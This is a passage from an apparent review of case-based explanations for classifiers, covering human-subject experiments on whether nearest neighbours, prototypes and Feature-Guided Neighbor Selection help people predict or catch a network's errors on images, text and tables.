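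The models were small, and the experiments do not show why the gradient-based rankings did so badly. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the data may have contained few texts with a strong influence on any particular answer. The BM25 results show that texts with similar gradients did exist. To reach 22 dB, the combination has to reproduce the query's gradient with a squared error of less than 1%, which suggests that the collection contained near-copies of many queries. Instruction datasets often reuse templates, and in Schoenegger and Roth's other study, BM25 frequently matched texts by their template.

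BM25 produced the best sets here, even though it ranks texts without using the model and so would fail the randomisation test completely. Texts with similar wording tend to have similar gradients, whether or not the model learned the answer from them. A developer could therefore use BM25 to find candidates with little compute, then use the model's gradients to reject those the model processes differently from the query. The developer would still have to train the model without the remaining texts before claiming that they caused the answer.

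## Experiments with people judging images

Automated tests can check which training examples a retriever selects, but not what people conclude from them. Experiments with people measure four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the network's output, whether they notice its errors, and whether they make better decisions. These outcomes can conflict. For example, someone who sees a parrot labelled "lorikeet" next to three similar lorikeets may find the display helpful and accept the label, although the bird is another species.

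People asked to predict which class an accurate network will choose can do well just by recognising the object. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, made the task harder by telling people which of two classes an image belonged to and asking whether a classifier would label it correctly. Answering that requires some idea of where the classifier fails.

### Familiar handwritten digits

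*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with a twin system for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Participants saw correct and incorrect outputs of a convolutional network. Some also saw the nearest training images, which COLE had retrieved, and others saw no cases. The researchers varied the network's error rate between 3% and 60%. Participants rated individual outputs for correctness and reasonableness, and the whole system for correctness, reasonableness, trust and satisfaction.

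People who were shown cases rated wrong outputs as less incorrect than people who were not, though they still recognised them as wrong. The cases did not change ratings of correct outputs, probably because people need no explanation when the network reads a 7 as a 7. They also did not improve trust in the system, and trust fell as the error rate rose, from 3% onwards.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people. The results were nearly the same, and trust fell once the error rate exceeded 4%. These appear to be two of the same three experiments, so the paper should not count as independent confirmation.

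Whether it is desirable for people to judge errors less harshly depends on their task. A developer may want to know that the training data make an error understandable, as the cursive sixes labelled 0 did. A clerk deciding whether to accept a reading gains nothing from finding a wrong one more reasonable. This does little harm with familiar digits, because the clerk can see what the digit is.

### An unfamiliar script

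Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested what happens when people can't see this for themselves. The 96 participants were native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Each person judged 21 outputs for MNIST digits and 21 for digits in Kannada, an Indian script, with 12 correct and 9 wrong in each set. Every output came with three training images from a twin system. Before starting on a script, participants saw an average image of each digit with its name. The researchers also matched the two sets on how much images differed from their class average, so messier handwriting is unlikely to explain the results.

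Participants rated their agreement with each output from 1 to 5. For the percentages, a rating of 4 or 5 counted as accepting the output and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

| | MNIST digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct outputs | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Agreement with wrong outputs | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct outputs that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that people rejected | 77% | 43% |
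| Helpfulness of cases for correct outputs | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of cases for wrong outputs | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per correct output | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds per wrong output | 15.4 | 15.4 |

When the script was unfamiliar, agreement was a full point higher for wrong outputs and half a point lower for correct ones. This interaction was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.77 out of a possible 1. Partial eta squared is the variation due to an effect divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

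The 43% may be worse than chance. The 96 people gave 1,152 ratings of correct Kannada outputs, but the percentage for those outputs is based on only 1,097, so it seems to leave out neutral ratings. If the percentage for errors also leaves them out, people accepted 57% of the Kannada errors that they didn't rate as neutral, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Ford and Keane's experiment shows that three similar cases are not enough to make up for unfamiliarity with a script. They conclude that cases did not help non-experts detect errors, but the experiment can't establish this because everyone saw cases. Without them, people might have detected even fewer errors, or more.

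The helpfulness ratings suggest that it is risky to rely on what people say they like. When outputs were wrong, people missed far more of the errors with Kannada than with MNIST, yet rated the cases slightly more helpful with Kannada. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the scripts.

### What an expert sees in a case

Someone who grew up with Arabic numerals knows how much a handwritten 2 can vary. It may have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, but a closed loop at the top would make it an 8. Three nearest neighbours that share the predicted label don't show where this limit lies, because they are all on the same side of it. Someone new to these numerals sees four similar shapes, the image and its three neighbours, and can't know that a small gap in one makes it a different digit.

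Psychological studies that Ford and Keane review suggest that this knowledge is specific to a subject. Fingerprint examiners match prints faster and more accurately than novices, even when the images are noisy, but they do no better than novices with upside-down faces. Trainee pathologists gradually became more efficient at finding the important details in slides during their residency. A display that suits a consultant may therefore be of little use to a trainee, and a consultant working outside their specialty may do no better than a trainee.

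Expertise also affects how people judge a system as a whole. In an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan, also covered in the review, domain experts trusted the system more if they saw correct outputs first than if they saw errors first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several errors.

One response is to choose different cases for different users. *I-CEE* (2023) selects the training images expected to be most informative for a user's level of expertise, and tests this with simulated users and 100 people. The simulated users learned to predict the model's decisions better from these images than from images selected in other ways. However, simulated users have only the knowledge gaps that their designers anticipated.

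### Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, propose another response, which is to show everyone more typical cases. Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS) prepares a set of important regions and a prototype for each class, and then looks for training images that match the prototype in those regions:

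1. Take 1,000 training images of the class. For each one, the method LIME hides random combinations of superpixels 500 times, fits a linear model to the network's responses and returns the superpixels that mattered most.
2. Combine these results across the images, keeping regions that appear often or in consistent places.
3. Neutralise each region across the images of the class and measure how much the network's confidence changes. This step uses SAGE, a method that estimates a feature's importance over a whole dataset. Discard the regions that have little effect.
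4. Group the remaining regions into seven clusters by shape, keep the most important one in each cluster, and remove any that nearly coincide with another. Each surviving region becomes a mask, with 1 for pixels inside it and 0 for pixels outside.
5. Compute the class prototype by taking the median of each pixel over all the training images of the class.
6. When the network predicts this class for a query, score the training images of the class and show the three with the lowest scores.

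The score of a training image N is

L = ρ (‖M₁ ⊙ (N − P)‖² + ‖M₂ ⊙ (N − P)‖² + … + ‖Mₖ ⊙ (N − P)‖²)

where P is the prototype, M₁ to Mₖ are the masks, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Suppose there is one mask, covering two pixels for which the prototype has the values 1 and 0. A training image with 0.9 and 0.1 there scores 0.02, and one with 0.3 and 0.8 scores 1.13, however the rest of the two images looks. A pixel that lies under two masks counts twice. The constant ρ multiplies every score equally, so it can't affect the ranking.

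This formula does not include the query. If the program scores all the training images of the predicted class, as in the description of the ranking step, every query that the network classifies as a 4 will get the same three fours. The three cases are then prototypes, and they reflect nothing about how the network processed the query except the label it assigned. Elsewhere, Ford and Keane describe re-ranking candidates that a twin system has already retrieved. In that version, the query could still affect which cases are shown by determining the candidates.

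A pixel-by-pixel median suits centred digits but would turn bird photographs into a blur. Ford and Keane tested the method only on Kannada digits and acknowledge that it may be less effective on natural images.

### The study of 98 people

Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups judged the same 36 network outputs, half of them wrong, for six Kannada digits that the network often confused. One group saw three cases chosen by FGNS and the other saw three chosen by COLE.

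| | FGNS | Ordinary neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong outputs (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Agreement with correct outputs (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Outputs that people judged rightly | 70% | 65% |
| Outputs that people judged wrongly | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per output | 12.9 | 15.7 |

The difference of 0.34 in agreement with wrong outputs is about 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The interaction between the type of case and the correctness of the output had a p-value of 0.003 and a partial eta squared of 0.085. The average participant judged about 25 of the 36 outputs correctly with FGNS and about 23 with ordinary neighbours. The mean agreement of 2.49 with wrong outputs lies halfway between disagreeing and being unsure, so participants still missed many errors.

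FGNS improved detection and speed, but ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups found the cases less helpful for wrong outputs (means between 3.11 and 3.27) than for correct ones. The lack of a gain in trust is reasonable, because the system was wrong half of the time and trusting it more would have been a mistake.

The paper states a sample of 98 people, but its statistics fit 100 better. In an analysis of variance with two groups of people, the error degrees of freedom equal the number of people minus 2. A sample of 98 would therefore give 96, but the paper reports 98. The test of the eight trust questions has 91 degrees of freedom, but would have 89 with 98 people. The reported effect size of 0.085 also matches 98 degrees of freedom, while 96 would give 0.087. The stated sample may leave out two people, or the analysis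 may include two whom the researchers meant to exclude. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusions. The analysis of response times has 93 degrees of freedom, which fits 95 people and is plausible after outliers were removed.

### Why more distant cases helped

The cases that FGNS selected were, on average, farther from the query than ordinary neighbours (6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the class prototype (4.14 against 5.55). These figures come from 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly classified digits.

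When a network misreads an odd-looking Kannada 3 as a 4, the nearest training images among the fours are likely to be the ones that look most like that 3, and many will be badly written. A person who can't read Kannada sees a good match and accepts the label. If shown typical fours instead, the person can see that they look different from the query without knowing the script. When the network is right, the query usually resembles both typical images of its class and its nearest neighbours, so the choice of cases makes little difference. This fits the results, in which agreement changed for wrong outputs but hardly changed for correct ones.

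This finding is compatible with the tests on tabular data, where people preferred cases near the decision boundary to the nearest neighbour, because people in those tests were asked which case better supported a prediction. A case that makes a wrong prediction more convincing is unsuitable for someone checking whether the prediction is right.

Ford and Keane also draw on an earlier study by Delaney and colleagues, in which people edited misclassified images to explain what was wrong with them. People often changed an image more than a counterfactual algorithm would, and made it more like a typical member of the class.

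The study doesn't show that the regions from LIME and SAGE contributed anything. Participants had seen examples of each digit at the start, so FGNS may have helped mainly by reminding them what the predicted digit looks like. A simpler method could do this with far less computation, by showing the three training images closest to the prototype overall or repeating the average digit next to every query. A third group given such a reminder without masks would have shown whether the regions helped.

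Typical cases also have a drawback for developers. Ordinary neighbours can include odd training images such as those cursive sixes, while FGNS would show three clean zeros, which make the error obvious but don't reveal its likely source.

### Photographs of objects and dogs

Researchers who use photographs can vary how familiar the subject is without teaching anyone a script, because most people can recognise a teapot but can't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 161 people on ImageNet and 159 on Stanford Dogs, an ImageNet subset with 120 breeds. Participants saw a photograph, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 network and its confidence score, and had to accept or reject the label. Each person judged 30 photographs that counted towards the results.

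Some groups also saw an explanation. Two kinds were saliency maps made with GradCAM, which uses gradients and activations, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that most raise the network's confidence. A third map marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. The case-based explanation showed the three training images from the predicted class whose representations in a late layer were closest to the test image's.

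| Mean accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday objects, people were most accurate when shown cases. Their accuracy was 3.6 points, or about half a standard deviation, higher than with the confidence score alone, but Nguyen and colleagues list significant differences only between cases and GradCAM and between cases and the prominent-object map. On dogs, cases significantly lowered accuracy, by 4.5 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

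These photographs were much harder than the usual mix. The image sets contained equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified ones and adversarial ones, which the network also got wrong. If participants saw the three types equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dogs.

The poor result on dogs probably has the same cause as the one on Kannada. The nearest photographs of a wrongly predicted breed show dogs that look very like the one in the query, and people without knowledge of breeds can't see the difference. Mistakes with everyday objects are easier to spot, as when a photograph of a parachute appears next to one of an ibex. Before every question, all groups saw a short definition of the predicted class and three training images that the network had classified with high confidence, so even the group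 with "no explanation" had seen some good examples of the breed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding near cases to typical ones, which made the results for dogs worse.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would perform on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, and compared this with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence score exceeds a threshold. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, against 80.8% for the rule, so human judgment helped even without an explanation. On dogs, the rule reached 81.1%, while people with confidence scores or maps averaged 76.5%, so someone without expert knowledge would have done better to follow the rule.

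In a smaller test with 11 AI experts, the three nearest images were significantly more useful than GradCAM on ImageNet. AI experts don't necessarily know much about dogs, so the test does not show how a breeder or a vet would have used the cases.

### Marking the regions that match

In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues published classifiers that choose training images by matching regions and mark the five best-matching pairs of regions in each. They tested these displays with 354 people on ImageNet and 355 on CUB's bird photographs. For each dataset, about 60 people used each of six displays, and each person accepted or rejected 30 labels. Half of the labels in the test sets were wrong. Participants first had to answer every question in a short qualifying round correctly, so the results apply to attentive users.

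People who saw marked regions judged the labels of both objects and birds more accurately than people who saw the cases of a plain nearest-neighbour classifier. They were also better at rejecting wrong labels than people who saw any other display in the study. Lay people know little about most of the 200 bird species, and marked regions show them a beak or a wing to compare, which may partly make up for not knowing where to look.

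The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because each display belonged to a classifier with its own predictions. The researchers also sampled the test photographs separately for each classifier, so the groups judged different photographs. For the nearest-neighbour classifiers, the confidence score was the share of the 20 nearest images that had the predicted class. If fewer than five of the 20 had that class, the display showed only those. A user who saw two images instead of five therefore had a visible sign of doubt, which the three images in the dog study could not give. To test the marks alone, the researchers also included versions with the same images and no marks.

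Nguyen and colleagues limited the display to five images because explanations with ten or more, such as ProtoPNet's, are hard to interpret.

The study also split the photographs between the classifier and people. It kept the classifier's label whenever the classifier's confidence was high, and people judged the rest. This was more accurate than having either the classifier or people judge all the photographs. Part of the gain comes from leaving the classifier the photographs it already labels well, so the gain should not be attributed entirely to the cases.

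### Predicting the output from examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked people to predict a network's output rather than check it. They adapted the design of HIVE, an earlier study of how well people can interpret visual explanations. The 125 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at ten photographs of scenes and guessed which of four classes the network had predicted for each.

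One group saw ten example images that the network assigned to a class. The other three groups ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", were present in the photograph, and a formula turned the ticks into a score for each class.

| | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Median seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example images | 60.0 | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| 8 concepts | 64.8 | 23.9 | 17.4 |
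| 16 concepts | 63.2 | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 63.6 | 22.2 | 46.2 |

Guessing would give 25%. The group shown examples scored 4.8 points below the best concept group, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. With about 31 people per group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The design also favoured the concepts. The accuracies for the concept groups come from applying the formula to the boxes people ticked, and the study used only photographs for which correct ticks produce the network's answer. Anyone who recognised every concept would therefore have scored 100%. People in the example group had to work out what the images had in common, yet they came close to the concept groups' accuracy in two-thirds of the time or less. This suggests that examples are a quick way to show people which images a network assigns to a class. These examples did not depend on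 the photograph being judged, though, so the result is only weak evidence about retrieving nearest neighbours.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, and people may have guessed many answers from what they already knew about kitchens and bedrooms. People's preferences again differ from the experimental results. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which people preferred concepts to examples and heat maps, and the Jeyakumar study, in which people preferred examples to saliency maps.

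### How the share of errors changes the verdict

Familiarity explains why cases helped with objects and hurt with dogs, since both experiments used the same mix of right and wrong labels. The mix varies widely among other studies, with errors making up 43% of the outputs in the first Kannada study, 50% in the FGNS study, and about two-thirds in the study with adversarial images.

The mix can reverse a result. Suppose that cases make people more willing to accept any label. Without cases they accept 85% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, and with cases they accept 95% and 40%. Their overall accuracy would then be:

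| Share of wrong labels | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 78% | 78% |
| 67% | 75% | 72% |

The same cases would look useful in the first experiment, useless in the second and harmful in the third, even though people behaved the same way in all three. Overall accuracy would also hide an increase in accepted wrong labels, which might matter most in a hospital. With 1,000 scans and an error rate of 5%, doctors shown the cases would make 90 more correct decisions overall, but they would accept 20 wrong labels instead of 15.

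An experiment can avoid this problem by reporting acceptance separately for correct and wrong outputs, as the Kannada studies did with their ratings. A developer can then calculate the expected result for their own system's error rate. But this assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, and they may check less carefully after a hundred correct outputs in a row.

The kind of error a classifier makes matters as well as the number of errors. The digit, dog, bird and scene classifiers in these experiments were ordinary convolutional networks, and some of their mistakes were obvious to anyone. More accurate networks make fewer obvious mistakes, and a larger share of their errors are probably ones that people would also find hard to avoid, such as confusing two similar breeds. If so, the experiments on Kannada and dogs are a better guide to how people will use image cases with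 current networks than the experiments on familiar digits.

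## Experiments with people on text, tables and several data types

People may use a retrieved text or table row differently from a retrieved photograph. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk the same question about networks for images, texts, sounds and heart signals.

### Preferences for images, texts, sounds and heartbeats

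The researchers trained a convolutional network for each of four tasks: naming objects in the small photographs of CIFAR-10, classifying tweets as positive or negative, recognising ten words in one-second recordings, and sorting heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG) into five types.

Their case-based method, ExMatchina, returns the training examples whose activations at the network's last convolutional layer have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Unlike COLE, it doesn't use the output weights.

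They compared it with five other methods. LIME and SHAP score parts of the input, such as words or regions. Anchor gives a rule, for example that a tweet containing a certain word will nearly always get the same prediction. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ produce heat maps. Each question showed an input, the predicted class and two explanations, and the participant chose the one that better explained the prediction. The researchers excluded people who answered too fast or failed too many check questions, which left 4,970 answers. The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was one of the two options.

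| Chosen when available (%) | Images | Tweets | Recordings | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMatchina | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| Saliency map | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |

People preferred examples for every type of data except tweets, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words. Anchor also picks out words but came last, so highlighting alone doesn't explain LIME's success.

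Every question has one winner, so each column averages 50% and a method's rate depends on the methods it was compared with. For tweets, examples were compared with LIME, SHAP and Anchor. For recordings and heartbeats, they were compared with SHAP and two kinds of heat map, which highlighted slices of a waveform. People may therefore have liked examples equally for tweets and heartbeats, but chosen them less often for tweets (43.7%, against 84.8% for heartbeats) because they found highlighted words much easier to interpret than highlighted waveforms.

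The rates also don't measure understanding. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer objected that the study never defined what makes an explanation "better", and others doubted that people without medical training could judge explanations of heartbeats. The examples may also have had an unfair advantage. If a network recognises an aeroplane by the sky around it, a heat map reveals this and looks wrong to a viewer, while the nearest training images look right because they show more aeroplanes in the sky. People may then prefer the examples because these hide the network's unreasonable reliance on the sky.

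The study had no group that saw random training examples of the predicted class, so it can't show whether people valued how the examples were chosen or just liked seeing any example of that class, such as a ship when the prediction was "ship". It also left out tables, on the grounds that developers usually model them with linear models or decision trees. That reason is weaker now that networks such as TabPFN exist.

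### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and excluded three. One task used single sentences from film reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative. The other used the Adult Census table, where a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

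The prototype condition used a network that compares the input with 40 learned prototypes per class for text and 20 for tables. The network scores each class by the input's similarity to the closest prototype of that class. Participants saw that prototype, the score and up to six words or columns that mattered most to the match, so the condition tested a case combined with feature scores rather than a case alone.

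There were two tests. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

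People could not succeed in either test by giving the true answer, because the model was wrong on half of the inputs and half of the edits changed its prediction. The table gives the change in people's accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both data types.

| | Accuracy before (%) | Prototypes | LIME | Edits towards the other class |
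|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.7 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Tables | 70.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Forward test | 69.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 |
| Counterfactual test | 63.1 | +9.5 ± 8.6 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |

Prototypes clearly helped only in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal suggest that they may be useful only when people can see them next to the input, which the forward test didn't allow. But the evidence is weak, because the study made 20 such comparisons (five methods across four groupings) and found two significant effects, when chance alone would produce about one. The intervals are also far too wide to show whether prototypes work better for text or for tables.

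Two of the film reviews show when a prototype is useful. In the original version of the first, the reviewer wrote that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, and the model classified the review as positive. The closest prototype was a review of another film that "isn't a great movie" but is acceptable. Both reviewers excuse a weak film, and the edited version kept that pattern, so a reader could guess that the prediction would stay positive. With either the prototype or LIME, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

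The second original review praised a bittersweet film for its human events. Its prototype praised a first-time director's handling of a screenplay, and the display marked no important words. The reader could see that both reviews were favourable but not which change would make the prediction negative. The edit made the prediction negative. With all the methods combined, only seven of 13 answers were right.

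Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Prototypes scored 4.45 for text and 4.20 for tables, where they ranked last of the five methods. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they gave an explanation a higher rating. So the preferences that Jeyakumar and colleagues collected may be weak evidence of whether people could have predicted what those networks would do.

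*Proto-lm* (2023) adds a comparison with random examples, which both of these studies lack. Proto-lm is a language model with a built-in prototype layer. Annotators predicted its outputs on two text tasks, including film review sentiment, and did better with prototypes the model had matched to the text than with random ones. This shows that the choice of cases matters, but not that people understood the model, because they saw prototypes for the same text whose label they had to predict. If the model calls a review positive and the matched prototypes are all favourable, an annotator can get the answer right by copying their sentiment. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing people on inputs other than the ones explained.

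*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's results on proxy tasks, such as predicting a model's output, did not predict how well they made actual decisions with the model's help. Their opinions of the explanations didn't predict this either.

### Advice about defendants and forests

Wang and Yin tested how people make decisions using two tabular datasets in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021). In one experiment, 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

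For each of 32 cases, each person made a first guess, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. One group saw predictions without explanations. The others also saw the importance of each feature to the model overall, each feature's contribution to the prediction, nearest neighbours or a counterfactual. The researchers tested whether an explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right and not when it was wrong.

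In the forest experiment, many of the explanations achieved none of the three. In the reoffending experiment, feature contributions achieved more of them than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model appropriately. An extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and found that feature contributions kept this advantage when the model was more complex.

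Both tasks used tables, so the data type can't explain the difference between them. Familiarity with the subject is the more likely reason, as it was for images, where cases helped with everyday objects and hurt with dog breeds.

### Advice about incomes and biographies

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) reported a result that favours examples. In the table task, 13 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 from nine columns of census data. In the text task, another 13 read online biographies and chose among five professions, such as surgeon and teacher. The study shows how people use cases, but because its models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, it doesn't show how well cases reflect a deep network.

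Participants first judged 16 inputs alone. They then judged the same inputs with the model's advice, eight with LIME scores and eight with examples. The examples were the two nearest training inputs, measured by straight-line distance between columns or word counts. The display showed each example's true answer and the model's prediction for it. The model's advice was right for ten of the 16.

| Right decisions (%) | Alone | With LIME | With examples |
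|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 61.1 | 60.6 | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 60.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 |

With examples, people did better than they had alone and better than the model, which was right 62.5% of the time. They could not have done this by copying the nearest example's label, which in general would be right for only 63% of incomes and 60% of biographies. However, nobody saw the model's advice without an explanation, so part of the gain over working alone may come from the advice itself.

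The published counts allow a closer look at the effect of right and wrong advice. This table compares people's decisions with and without advice on the same inputs:

| Right decisions (%) | Right advice: alone | Right advice: with it | Wrong advice: alone | Wrong advice: with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, LIME | 74 | 86 | 36 | 18 |
| Incomes, examples | 72 | 91 | 46 | 38 |
| Biographies, LIME | 72 | 89 | 44 | 23 |
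| Biographies, examples | 63 | 85 | 51 | 49 |

Wrong advice shown with LIME explanations cut people's accuracy by about half. Wrong advice shown with examples lowered it much less, but people had done better alone on the inputs in that condition. Correct advice helped with both kinds of explanation.

As with images, the results depend on the share of wrong predictions, and the researchers deliberately included many in the experiment. On ordinary data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. If people responded to right and wrong advice on this data as they did in the experiment, those shown examples would get 80.7% of incomes and 75.8% of biographies right, about the same as the models alone. People shown LIME explanations would get about 73% right on both tasks.

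The sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and decline to compare the two tasks, which differed in more than data type. Their results are still evidence against a general rule that examples suit tables but not text, or the reverse.

### Why the examples exposed wrong advice

Participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of why examples helped. Several found that highlighted words interrupted their reading. One described scanning the coloured words of a biography instead of reading it. With examples, people could read the biography first and form their own opinion.

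Examples also taught people new facts. One participant first thought a person was a psychologist, but changed the answer to teacher after noticing that an example mentioned the same organisation, a book club connected with teaching. Highlighting words could not have taught the participant this, because it shows which words the model uses but not what they imply about someone's job.

The clearest pattern, though, concerns the model's mistakes on the examples themselves. Adding up the counts for both tasks gives these totals for wrong advice:

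| Model's predictions for the two examples | Times people got wrong advice | Times they still decided rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 9 |
| One right | 22 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |

People usually rejected wrong advice if the model had also been wrong about both examples, and usually accepted it otherwise. This signal was reliable, because the model had never been wrong about both examples when its advice was right. But a program could give the same warning without showing any examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of seeing similar people from the benefit of learning that the model had been wrong about them.

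This matters for deep networks because they often classify nearly all their training data correctly. The two nearest training examples would then rarely both be misclassified, and the display would lose its most useful part. A developer could instead retrieve labelled examples held out from training. Kenny and Keane's procedure of removing misclassified examples before retrieval would also remove the warning.

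In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, a mushroom-picking experiment with 501 people, nearest neighbours improved decisions the most. Explanations of all kinds seemed most effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong label or trust a right one. This may also help explain the poor results with dog breeds and Kannada digits. For dogs, the display showed only images of the predicted breed, so it gave people no reason to doubt a wrong label.

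Chen and colleagues report that Wang and Yin found examples worse than feature-based explanations at helping people rely on a model appropriately. They also mention that Wang and Yin looked specifically for examples with different true labels. If every display contains such an example, people can no longer use disagreement between the examples to tell doubtful predictions from safe ones. This is one possible reason for the conflicting results, but the tasks and participants also differed.

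### Counterfactuals and the number of changes

Counterfactuals did not clearly help in either experiment that included them. The last column of Hase and Bansal's results is for a method that searches for an edited input that changes the prediction while changing as few words or columns as possible. Participants saw up to the last four changes, one at a time, with the model's score after each. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 points on tables and fell by 1.9 on text, both well within the margin of error.

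One counterfactual for the bittersweet film changed "bittersweet" to "sappy" and altered two other words. The version that participants had to judge changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and "rich" to "vibrant", among other edits. A reader can't easily tell whether the two sets of changes affect the model in the same way. A counterfactual shows one set of changes that leads to another prediction, and people may need to see several before they can judge an input with different changes.

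Neither experiment compared counterfactuals that had few changes with ones that had many, so they don't show how many differences people can use. They also didn't separate changed categories from changed numbers. People's preference for two or three differences supports Keane and Smyth's method, but ratings did not predict performance in the studies described here. The comments that Chen and colleagues quote are consistent with people using a small number of differences. Participants saw nine columns but tended to reason about one or two at a time, such as hours worked and education, or whether a particular degree matters at a particular age.

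An applicant shown a counterfactual income of $58,000 can't tell whether $57,000 would have been enough. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactuals that give an interval instead of a single value. They note that almost no experiments compare different subtypes of explanation, so developers have little evidence for choosing between a single value, an interval and a real row of data.

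### Does reading time explain the differences?

Reading time alone can't explain why examples did so much worse with tweets. It may play a part, since people can compare images at a glance but have to read texts. Participants also had to play the recordings one after another, and their preference for examples was weaker there than with images or heartbeats. But the preference was still clear at 70.9%, and reading a few tweets takes hardly longer than playing a few recordings.

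The quality of the retrieved cases could explain the results at least as well. Jeyakumar and colleagues found that the nearest images usually showed the object in a similar position and at a similar size, while the nearest tweets could look unrelated to the query. As with film reviews, classifying a tweet's sentiment requires little information about its topic, so the network may not represent the topic.

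The retrieval method may have made this worse. In *ExMatchina*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues recommend that their software use the layer just after the last convolution, such as one that joins all the convolution's activations into a single vector. That vector records where each feature occurs. Suppose a feature responds to the word "love", which comes first in one four-word tweet and last in another. Its activations are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the cosine between them is 0. Adding them up over positions would give 1 for both tweets, and they would match. Sensitivity to position can produce pleasingly similar pictures when the data are images, but it separates tweets that express the same thing in a different order.

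Highlights are also easier to judge in tweets than in heartbeats. A word such as "awful" has an obvious sentiment, so people can tell whether highlighting it makes sense. Someone without medical training learns little from a highlighted slice of a heartbeat, but can still see that two heartbeats have the same shape. LIME's advantage with tweets may therefore come from the task, and it might shrink if the label depended on a whole argument instead of a few emotional words.

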